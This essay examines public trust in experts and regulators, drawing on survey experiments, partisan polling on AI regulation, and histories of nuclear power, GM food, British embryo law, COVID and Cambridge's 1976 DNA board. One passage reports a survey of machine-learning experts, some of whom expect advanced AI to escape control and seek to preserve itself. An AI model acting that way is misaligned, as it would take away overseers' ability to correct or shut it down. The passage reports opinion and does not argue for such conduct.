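Someone who wanted a different decision-maker might still accept the decision once it is made. Political scientists use the term outcome favourability for whether a decision gives a person what they wanted. In two survey experiments reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who had wanted something else.

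A larger set of experiments in Sweden compared this effect with the effect of the procedure. In some, the researchers gave school classes a sum of money, about $290 on average, and had each class either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. In others, people read about a decision such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. The researchers varied how the decision was made, for instance by direct vote, elected representatives or expert officials. Participants then rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the result.

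Procedure and outcome can each affect acceptance through perceived fairness, but the outcome also affects it directly. Let $p$ and $o$ be the effects of a better procedure and a welcome outcome on perceived fairness, $f$ the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, and $d$ the direct effect of the outcome. Then

$$\text{effect of procedure}=pf \qquad\qquad \text{effect of outcome}=of+d$$

With invented values of 0.2 for both $p$ and $o$, 0.5 for $f$ and 0.1 for $d$, a better procedure raises acceptance by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A welcome outcome raises it by 0.2, even though both affect perceived fairness equally. The Swedish results were similar, with the outcome having about twice the effect of the procedure overall. In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people thought the process fairer when they liked the result.

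That comparison is likely to make procedure look influential, because more than half of the experiments compared a direct vote, which is probably the most popular procedure a government can offer, with a decision by experts or representatives. Acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or elected representatives made the decision. Handing an unpopular decision about AI to an expert panel may therefore not make people more willing to accept it.

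Most of the Swedish participants were high-school students, which is a weakness, but a follow-up with 1,001 adults about a local ban on begging produced similar results. People were far more willing to accept the decision if they agreed with it, and a referendum had no clear advantage over the local council in winning acceptance.

A more important difference from frontier AI is that almost everyone has an opinion on begging or religious symbols. Outcome favourability cannot influence people who don't want any particular outcome. Many people who had no opinion in Verasight's poll on Anthropic's models would presumably accept either verdict, unless something later changed their minds.

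Evidence from Finland is more encouraging for experts. In early 2025, 2,546 Finns rated a report on a political issue. The report was presented as coming from university researchers, the government or a think tank. Attributing it to the researchers instead of the government raised its perceived accuracy by 8 points out of 100, but raised the perceived desirability of changing policy in response by only 3. The researchers therefore gained more deference on facts than on decisions.

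The gain in accuracy was also almost 8 points larger among people whose views the report contradicted than among those whose views it supported. This is probably because people will believe a conclusion they welcome from almost anyone, but look more closely at the source of one they dislike. People can evidently defer on facts even when they dislike the conclusion, and deference may even matter most then. But the Finnish researchers made many such comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant for views on whether changing policy was desirable, so the pattern may not hold up.

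The university's advantage in perceived accuracy was 5.5 points larger among people who considered the issue especially important, although the researchers had expected the source to matter less to them. This result need not contradict the spatial model, which concerns who should decide. Someone who cares deeply about immigration may want the best available research on it without wanting researchers to set the policy.

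A second Finnish experiment tested a much less popular idea, a ban on certain lawful demonstrations. Participants rated its acceptability at 23 out of 100 on average. The rating was 4.5 points higher when the proposal came from university researchers rather than the government, a real effect but far too small to make the ban popular.

### Who counts as an expert

People who dislike an expert's conclusion can also decide that the expert isn't much of an expert. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, has studied this as cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. For example, people who value individual freedom and established authority tend to doubt environmental dangers that would justify restricting business. In an experiment by Kahan and his colleagues, people read about a scientist with excellent credentials. They were much more likely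 to consider him a trustworthy expert when the view attributed to him fitted their values, even though his credentials were the same either way.

If people judge AI experts in this way, two citizens could both tell a pollster that independent experts should decide, though one might be thinking of researchers who warn of catastrophe and the other of researchers who dismiss the idea. They would disagree once a government appointed a particular expert.

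Other people distrust experts whatever the experts conclude. Merkley (2020), in *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus*, argues that ideology cannot fully explain why the public disagrees with scientists on questions that are not very political, and points to anti-intellectualism, a general mistrust of intellectuals and experts. In the General Social Survey and his own survey of 3,600 Americans, anti-intellectualism was strongly associated with opposition to scientific positions on subjects such as climate change and nuclear power. In an experiment, telling highly anti-intellectual people what most experts believed made them *more* opposed to the experts' position.

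According to Scientific American, nearly a third of Americans have held anti-intellectual views at any given time in recent decades, and Republicans became especially likely to hold them after the rise of the Tea Party movement in the 2010s.

An expert panel that includes respected people with different values might counter cultural cognition by reassuring citizens who would otherwise dismiss the panel as belonging to the other side. It would do little to counter anti-intellectualism among citizens who mistrust experts in general, and who might react badly to hearing that the panel was unanimous.

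### Whose government is regulating AI

People may also judge a regulator by the party in power. Pew Research Center asked Americans about their confidence in AI regulation in August 2024, under President Joe Biden, and again in February 2026, under President Donald Trump. Its report *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters, including people who lean towards it, who had little or no confidence.

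| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Distrust of the government rose by only 5 points overall because a 9-point fall among Republicans partly offset a 20-point rise among Democrats. Distrust of AI companies stayed at 59% because a fall among Republicans cancelled out a rise among Democrats.

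Party loyalty is the obvious explanation, but policy may have contributed. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and in the autumn of 2026, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Many Democrats may have lost confidence in the government because its policy had moved further from what they wanted, as the spatial model would predict. Two surveys are not enough to separate the effect of policy from dislike of the president.

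Party also explains only part of the distrust. In 2026, 61% of Republicans still had little or no confidence in a government led by their own party, compared with 54% of Democrats under Biden.

Many Americans trust neither party to handle AI well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research between 24 and 28 September 2026. In it, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job of handling AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Results were similar in March, when a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that 20% of voters thought the Republicans were better on AI, 19% the Democrats, and 33% thought both inadequate. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

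Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. An AI regulator that focused on human control would therefore start with support in both parties, though the Pew figures suggest it could lose some of that support if people came to see it as the president's.

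### When scientists contradict each other in the news

People who rely on experts have a problem when the experts disagree. Andrew Binder and two colleagues, including Dominique Brossard, tested how the press can ease or worsen this problem. According to NC State's *Nuance or Conflict?*, they measured 250 college students' deference to scientific authority and divided them into four groups. One group read a news story about nanotechnology that presented scientists as openly in conflict. Another read a version in which the scientists still disagreed but each explained the limits of their own view, for example by noting a lack of data. A third read a story without quotations, and the last read nothing.

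For most students, the stories did not significantly change how risky they thought nanotechnology was. But among highly deferent students, those who had read about open conflict thought it significantly riskier than those who had read the more careful version. Deferent students in the other two groups fell about halfway between, so it seems that the careful version reassured readers and the conflict version alarmed them.

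It makes sense that deferent people would react most. If they base their view of a technology on trust in scientists, a public quarrel removes that basis, while people who pay little attention to scientists have no such basis to lose. But the evidence is thin. Each group had only about 60 students, of whom perhaps a third were highly deferent, so the main result would rest on around 20 people per group.

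Arguments about frontier AI often reach the public as a contest between people who predict disaster and people who mock them. NC State reports that journalists' choices affected readers who defer to scientists, even though the scientists disagreed in both versions of the story. If the same applies to AI, two scientists who disagree about a model's safety could limit the damage to public confidence by explaining what each is unsure of, provided reporters print their explanations.

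### Telling people how many experts agree

Science communicators often try to counter the impression of conflict with consensus messages, which tell people what share of scientists hold a view. The best known is that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. According to the gateway belief model, people who learn of such a consensus first correct their estimate of how many scientists agree. That changes their own belief about the facts, which makes them worry more and support action.

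In a 2026 experiment, about 1,630 Americans estimated what share of scientists, Democrats or Republicans supported expanding nuclear power, saw the actual figure for that group, and then estimated again. The figure for scientists was 65%. Those who saw it raised their estimates by about 9 points more than people who saw figures for a political party. This effect shrank by just over one point with each step from very liberal to very conservative on a seven-point scale.

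The later steps of the gateway belief model did not follow. The message about scientists raised people's estimates, but these increases were associated with *less* favourable attitudes towards nuclear power and less trust in scientists. The researchers suggest that people may feel bad about discovering they were wrong. This is hard to confirm because everyone saw some kind of message and the researchers measured attitudes only afterwards, so we can't tell what participants would have thought of nuclear power without one.

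People also have good reasons to find a 65% majority less persuasive than a 97% one. Anyone who hears that 65% of scientists support something also learns that about a third may not. Whether a country should expand nuclear power is also only partly a scientific question, since a person could accept everything scientists say about reactor safety and still object to the cost. Accepting the nuclear message therefore meant deferring to scientists on a decision, rather than on a fact as with the climate message.

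AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments about AI risk and estimated it again. The first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged.

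The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument for raising people's estimates. This surprised AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, because people who worry about extinction constantly cite expert opinion. The result looks like a failure to defer to experts.

A reader who commented on the results suggested a different explanation. The argument said that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability and mentioned 5% as an example. That is well below what most participants had already said. Someone who started at 24% and gave the experts' figure a quarter of the weight would move to

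$$0.75\times 24\%+0.25\times 5\%\approx 19\%$$

This person has become less worried because they deferred to experts. If that is what happened, people who started below 5% should have raised their estimates, and an argument that quoted 30% should have raised most estimates. Both predictions would be easy to test.

The result may also be noise. If each argument went to about the same number of people, around 45 read the one about experts, and perhaps 16 of them changed their answer. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy claiming that AI might contribute a lot to music production, yet people rated it the third most compelling. The test does show how badly a message can go wrong if its author doesn't know what the audience already believes. A 5% chance of extinction is alarming to a specialist, but it would have reassured many of these participants because they already thought the risk was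 higher.

### Why AI experts disagree

AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk, so no one can honestly tell the public that they have reached a consensus. To find out why, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.) Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Those in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

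The answers also varied with respondents' jobs. These are average levels of agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
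| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Many experts did not know the research on AI safety well. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being shut down. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which concerns how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

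Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they have not read the safety literature, rather than because they have considered its arguments and rejected them. If so, citizens should give more weight to the experts who know that literature. But people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about its dangers, and the evidence fits that explanation just as well. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

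One part of the survey counts against the idea that more reading would bring experts together. Most participants read a short warning about advanced technology, and the others read a short, ordinary news article about AI. Neither passage changed their opinions much, though a few pages may be too little to change a specialist's mind.

The sample was small and probably not typical. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field had also attended, so their averages could be quite different in another sample. AI has also advanced rapidly since the survey. At the time, 42% of respondents believed human-level AI was too far away to worry about, and some of them may have changed their minds.

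Still, if experts' opinions come in clusters, counting experts becomes a poor way to decide whom to believe. Suppose that each expert is right 70% of the time and reaches a view independently of the others. For someone who starts with no opinion, the odds in favour of the majority view are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{m-n}$$

where $m$ experts are on one side and $n$ are on the other. A split of 65 to 35 would then give odds of about 100 billion to one, which is absurd. The calculation goes wrong by treating every expert as a separate source of evidence. If all 65 hold their view because they think of AI as a tool, and all 35 hold theirs because they think of it as an agent, there are really only two judgements to compare, and the odds are even. Real experts are somewhere between these extremes, but a majority of them still tells a citizen much less than its size suggests.

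Field's respondents did agree on some practical points. Although 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views. Only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. A citizen who wants to defer to AI experts therefore learns little from them about how likely a catastrophe is, but gets a fairly clear answer that somebody should be working to prevent one.

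## How trust was won and lost over earlier technologies

Most surveys about AI are only a year or two old, so they cannot show what happens to public trust over decades or after a disaster. Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, research on human embryos and the COVID-19 pandemic have longer records. In each case, experts or officials asked people to accept decisions that few could check. Experts and officials lost a good deal of trust over nuclear power, GM food and the pandemic, but British embryo researchers won Parliament's consent and kept it.

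### Reactors and the people who ran them

In 1954, the US Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics complained that an agency could not judge reactors impartially while encouraging companies to build them. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Cohen and Lichter write in *Nuclear Power* that professionals once had considerable freedom to make decisions about the technology, but that activists, concerned citizens and the media gained a large say during the 1970s, even though most scientific experts still supported it.

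The new regulator was four years old when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls taken over the following ten months. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points in the Harris poll. The lead shrank to one point just afterwards, recovered to 19 points by August and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Only 7% of the public would have to switch from support to opposition to produce that overall drop of 14 points.

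After the Three Mile Island accident, people judged the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, more harshly than the regulator. Majorities consistently accused the company of concealing the danger, while 44% rated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's performance positively and 41% negatively. According to *Nuclear reactions*, trust in the nuclear industry fell to an all-time low after the accident. Yet in a poll of the Rocky Mountain states, 70% still thought engineers could make safety systems good enough to prevent such accidents. Many people seem to have lost more trust in the industry's managers than in its technology.

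The Three Mile Island accident may also get too much of the blame for opposition to nuclear plants, since most of the rise probably came before it. Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in 1976 and 60% in April 1979, just after the accident. But Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and another poll that repeated the Harris question shortly after the accident found almost no change.

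The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was a far worse accident, and it affected many countries to very different degrees. In *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, Hohenemser and Renn (1988) compared the rise in opposition to nuclear power in each country with the average radiation dose per person over fifty years.

| Country | Rise in opposition just after the accident | Average dose (millisieverts) |
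|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 points | 0.004 |
| France | 12 points | 0.22 |
| Greece | about 30 points | 0.48 |
| Finland | about 30 points | 0.83 |
| Yugoslavia | about 30 points | 3.5 |

After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power tended to rise more where the radiation dose was higher, so Hohenemser and Renn concluded that the public had reacted surprisingly rationally. But the relationship was loose. Opinion shifted about as much in Greece as in Yugoslavia, although the dose in Greece was a seventh as large. More fallout presumably also meant more news coverage and official warnings, either of which could have changed opinions even if people didn't know the dose.

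In France, 63% of people were convinced the government was not telling the truth, but opposition to nuclear power rose by only 12 points. People can evidently stop believing officials about a technology without turning against it to the same extent. A year after the accident, opposition had fallen somewhat, but it had not returned to its earlier level in any country.

Chernobyl's effect on American opinion of nuclear power is uncertain. The sociologist Eugene Rosa writes in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that it turned ambivalence into firm opposition by a large majority. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa concludes from 26 years of polls that Chernobyl had little effect and that much of the change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Since one scholar drew both conclusions from similar data, the timing of a shift in the polls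 is weak evidence that a disaster caused it.

Support for nuclear power eventually recovered. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants. In 2025, 61% favoured nuclear energy, one point below the record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* The two questions differ, and people remain warier of a nearby plant, which 53% opposed in Gallup (2026). Support had also fallen to 44% in the mid-2010s, which Gallup attributed mainly to cheap oil and gas. The recovery may therefore reflect demand for electricity more than new trust in the industry or its regulator.

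### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The best-known claim about how trust changes comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on nuclear power. In 1993, he asked college students how much different news stories about a nuclear plant in their community would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Bad events are more noticeable, and people give them more weight. Someone who has stopped trusting a manager may also avoid the contact that would change their mind.

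People might respond this way even if they had no psychological bias towards bad news, because an accident can be much better evidence than a quiet year. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds that a company is well run:

$$\frac{P(\text{well run}\mid\text{event})}{P(\text{badly run}\mid\text{event})}=\frac{P(\text{well run})}{P(\text{badly run})}\times\frac{P(\text{event}\mid\text{well run})}{P(\text{event}\mid\text{badly run})}$$

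Suppose a woman is 80% sure that her local plant is well run, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks a well-run plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a badly run one has a 10% chance. A year without an accident multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and raises her confidence to 81%. If there is an accident instead, the odds are divided by ten and her confidence falls to 29%. She would then need about 24 years without an accident to return to 80%.

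On this account, good news can restore trust quickly if badly run companies would seldom produce it. If well-run companies are ten times as likely as badly run ones to let outsiders shut them down, a company's agreement to this would take the woman from 29% back to 80%. This fits a result in Slovic's own study, in which the only good news with a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant.

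Later studies found that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food. Bad news again affected trust more than good news, but prior beliefs explained much of the difference. People who already dislike GM food readily believe bad news about it and are suspicious of good news. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on the nuclear industry and the food supply, likewise found that initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. People can therefore remain distrustful after good news, or keep their trust after bad news if they had enough to begin with.

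The students in Slovic's study and the respondents in Poortinga and Pidgeon's also rated news items in a questionnaire. Real institutions usually face a long series of events, and their critics and defenders argue over what each one means.

### GM food after mad cow disease

GM food arrived in Britain just after an unrelated government failure over BSE, or "mad cow disease". For years, ministers had assured the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of BSE in British cattle. In March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans as a fatal brain disease, which has since killed more than 170 people in Britain. A public inquiry later concluded that the government had not lied about the risk, but had been so anxious to prevent an overreaction that it reassured people too much.

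The first shipments of American GM soya reached Europe in autumn 1996. Regulators and companies said it was safe to eat, much as British ministers had said of beef during the BSE epidemic. By the end of the decade, British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands and EU governments had stopped approving new GM crops, a freeze that lasted until 2004. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that support for GM food fell in most member states between 1996 and 1999.

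BSE, a common explanation for the backlash against GM food, probably did make official assurances less believable in Britain, but it can't be the only cause. More than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, four years before Austria found its first case of BSE. Labels may also have mattered. British supermarkets had been selling a clearly labelled and fairly cheap purée made from GM tomatoes since early 1996, and plenty of people bought it. But GM soya came mixed with ordinary soya in processed foods, so shoppers couldn't choose or avoid it.

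In the summer of 2003, the British government held a national debate called *GM Nation?* to find out what people thought of GM crops. Organisers held hundreds of public meetings and collected about 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of those who returned a form said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. In a representative survey from the same summer, about a third of people opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it and many took neither side. Anyone could attend the meetings, so they attracted people who already cared about the issue, most of whom were hostile to GM. The debate was therefore a poor measure of how many opponents there were, though it was good evidence of how strongly they felt.

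In 2004, the government accepted one variety of GM maize in principle, but its developer soon dropped plans to sell it. British farmers have still not grown GM crops commercially. A 2023 law made it easier to market crops with more limited genetic changes in England. Pollsters seldom ask about trust in the regulator when they survey people on GM food, so it is hard to say whether that trust ever recovered.

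In 2000, GM maize that US regulators had approved only as animal feed turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled the products, but farmers kept planting GM crops, which now make up over 90% of the country's maize and soya. Deference may be part of the reason, since Brossard and Nisbet found that New Yorkers who deferred to scientists were more supportive of agricultural biotechnology. But many Americans tell pollsters that GM food is unsafe, and for a long time few packages were labelled to show whether they contained any. Americans may have accepted it as much out of habit and ignorance as out of trust. Europe and the United States also differ in their farm policies, campaign groups and food labels, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of trust.

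### Britain's law on embryos

Scientists seemed likely to lose the early dispute over embryo research in Britain. After the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend how the law should treat fertility treatment and research. Its 1984 report proposed letting scientists study human embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Around the fifteenth day, the first trace of the future body appears, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee based the time limit on this biology, but had to decide on other grounds how much protection an embryo deserves.

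Even after the report, members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 in 1985 for a bill that would have banned the research. The bill failed only because it ran out of time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing system, while researchers and patients campaigned for the work to continue. In 1990, members voted 364 to 193 to permit research within the 14-day limit.

The law created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses clinics and research. Its chair and most of its members must come from outside medicine and embryo research. Scientists advise the authority and sit on it, but they can't outvote the other members. Parliament keeps the power to change the limit.

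Mitochondrial donation tested this arrangement. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in that DNA can cause severe inherited disease. Doctors can avoid passing it on by combining the parents' main genetic material with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Critics spoke of "three-parent babies" and of a first step towards designing children. The authority asked scientists to review the safety of the technique several times, and in 2012 it consulted the public through workshops, open meetings, a representative survey and an online questionnaire. Most people who answered the open questionnaire objected, while the survey and workshops found more support, much the same split as in *GM Nation?*

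The House of Commons approved mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015. Clinics still need a licence and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority's permission for each patient. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies conceived using the technique.

Supporters of expert regulation often treat this history as a model. It is hard to tell whether lay members, clear limits and early consultation won the public's trust, because the record consists mainly of votes and consultations, with no long series of polls like the one for nuclear power. The outcome may also have other explanations. Embryo research promised to help identifiable families and exposed hardly anyone else to risk, and no large company stood to make a fortune from it. If the 1985 bill had passed, historians might now regard the Warnock committee as a failure.

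### The pandemic

COVID-19 gave scientists more influence over daily life than almost any earlier event. Governments closed schools and businesses on the advice of epidemiologists, and some ministers said they were simply following the science. Many people welcomed this at first, and research from the University of St. Gallen found that technocratic attitudes became somewhat more common. In a British study, *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues found that the pandemic raised trust in the relevant sciences but also made it more polarized.

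The same division developed in the United States, where overall trust fell. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports how many people have confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Its party figures include people who lean towards each party.

| Confidence in scientists | January 2019 | April 2020 | December 2021 | October 2023 | October 2025 |
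|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, at least a fair amount | 86% | 87% | 77% | 73% | 77% |
| Republicans, at least a fair amount | 82% | 85% | 63% | 61% | 65% |
| Democrats, at least a fair amount | 91% | 91% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| All adults, a great deal | 35% | 39% | 29% | 23% | 28% |

Between January 2019 and April 2020, the share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence rose from 43% to 52%, while the share of Republicans stayed at 27%. So the parties had already begun to move apart when overall trust peaked. Republican confidence fell sharply over the next twenty months and has hardly changed since.

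Officials changed their advice on masks, and people argued bitterly over closed schools and compulsory vaccination. Because all this happened at once and during a presidential election, the polls cannot show how much each contributed to the loss of trust in scientists. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community dropped sharply in 2022, as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. The share with at least some confidence has stayed above 80% for fifty years, so many people seem to have become lukewarm rather than hostile.

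In 2024, Americans disagreed about how much scientists should help shape public policy, with Democrats far more likely to want them to play an active part, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024).

The largest recent loss of trust came after the COVID-19 emergency ended. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, tracked trust in health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. Trust stayed close to 75% from 2022 to 2025, then fell from 77% to 50% within a year. It fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans.

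Party loyalty alone does not explain this very well. President Trump was already in office in March 2025, when 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC. Over the following year, according to *Americans’ trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds* (Mogensen, 2026), Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed long-serving vaccine scientists, and senior officials resigned or accused him of forcing them out. The CDC also tried to reduce the number of vaccines it recommends for children. In the Harvard poll, 68% of the public thought leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much, and 60% thought agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes.

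Another poll found a smaller drop in trust in federal recommendations on childhood vaccines, from 71% in June 2025 to 60% in March 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*. Trust fell by 15 points among Democrats and 6 among Republicans. The two polls started at different times and covered different advice, but both suggest that people noticed what had happened to the agency.

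People also judged the agency separately from the profession. In spring 2026, 78% trusted university scientists and researchers for health recommendations, and 70% trusted their local health department. Mistrust also grew outside health. *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that mistrust of federal information on education rose from 37% in 2019 to 53% in 2026.

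Britain has had no comparable collapse. In a survey of 4,262 adults, 63% rated their trust in scientists at seven out of ten or more and 5% at three or less, according to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026). Trust depended less on how expert people thought scientists were than on whether they felt scientists were on the side of people like them. Among Green supporters, 71% felt this, compared with 32% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'*. Research published by Wellcome, a health charity, describes British trust in science as relatively unpolarised but increasingly lukewarm and conditional.

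### What carries over to AI

When people lost trust in these cases, they often complained about conduct as well as mistakes. They accused Metropolitan Edison of hiding the danger, French officials of not telling the truth, and the CDC's leaders of putting their own beliefs first. This fits the evidence that people judge experts partly by their motives. But it doesn't show that honest institutions keep their trust, because the well-known cases mostly involve something going wrong, and few pollsters would ask about a regulator that had done its job without incident for decades.

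Other features appear in only one case. Radiation from a single reactor spread across a continent, so people far away had reason to worry. Early GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, which gave shoppers little reason to accept even a small risk. Pandemic rules restricted everyone, so few people could avoid having an opinion on them.

AI is most like nuclear power and GM crops in that a few companies build and profit from it. The British survey suggests this will make trust harder to win, because only 34% of people had high trust in scientists who work for private companies. Governments also want their national AI industries to succeed while trying to keep AI safe, the same conflict Congress ended by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission.

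AI changes much faster than any of the other technologies. Britain passed a law eight years after appointing the Warnock committee, and voted on mitochondrial donation more than two years after the consultation on it. Companies can release several generations of AI models in that time. A legislature could still agree on limits in advance and let a licensing body decide on individual models, as Britain did with embryos. But the 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted for decades partly because embryos always develop in the same way, and no similar boundary exists for AI.

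Many people already use AI themselves, whereas hardly anyone ran a nuclear reactor or held an embryo licence. The benefits may make them more forgiving after an accident, as demand for electricity seems to have helped nuclear power recover. But continued use would be weak evidence of trust. Americans kept eating GM food that many considered unsafe, and people whose employers require them to use a chatbot have even less choice.

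AI companies have less trust to lose than the CDC had. Most Americans already have little or no confidence in them, which puts them closer to the nuclear industry's position after Three Mile Island. If the studies on prior beliefs are right, the public will readily believe bad news about these companies and doubt good news. Independent evaluators have a lot of goodwill but hardly any record to support it, and even the CDC, with a record going back to 1946, lost a third of its public trust in a single year.

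## What citizens conclude after studying a question

Most people who answer polls about AI have not studied the subject, so their willingness to leave decisions to experts could reflect how little they know. Citizens' panels partly test this, because their members, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. If people deferred only because they knew too little, members who had spent months on a question might want to take the decision away from experts and officials. The panels on record have mostly recommended a more conventional arrangement in which experts advise or inspect and public authorities make the rules.

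### A lay board on gene splicing

In 1976, Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. After two crowded hearings, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and for a board to review them, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

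In a letter to the council published by the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explains how he chose the board. He decided against mixing supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over everyone else. He also decided against a board of scientists. The dispute had begun among scientists, he wrote, and it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

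Sullivan instead named nine residents, whom The Harvard Crimson described as laymen. They included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. According to Cambridge Day, none had experience in biological research. Sullivan picked them himself and at least two had sat on the city council, so they were not a random sample of the city.

The board could request reports from Harvard and MIT, ask for laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire its own consultants. It met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Members had a good chance to hear scientists challenge each other's claims, although Cambridge Day reports that those who favoured the research argued more skilfully.

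The board unanimously recommended that the research continue under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research. It relied on federal experts for the basic safety standards but did not let the universities police themselves. Laboratories would have to train their staff, test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether the organisms had survived in workers' bodies. Each university's safety committee would need at least one community member with no ties to the university.

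The council used its power to act on this advice. Dalton reported in *CERB Proposals Become Law* that Mayor Alfred Vellucci first proposed banning the research completely. When that failed, he joined the other eight members in voting for the board's proposals. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also created a permanent city committee to review experiments and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could shut them down.

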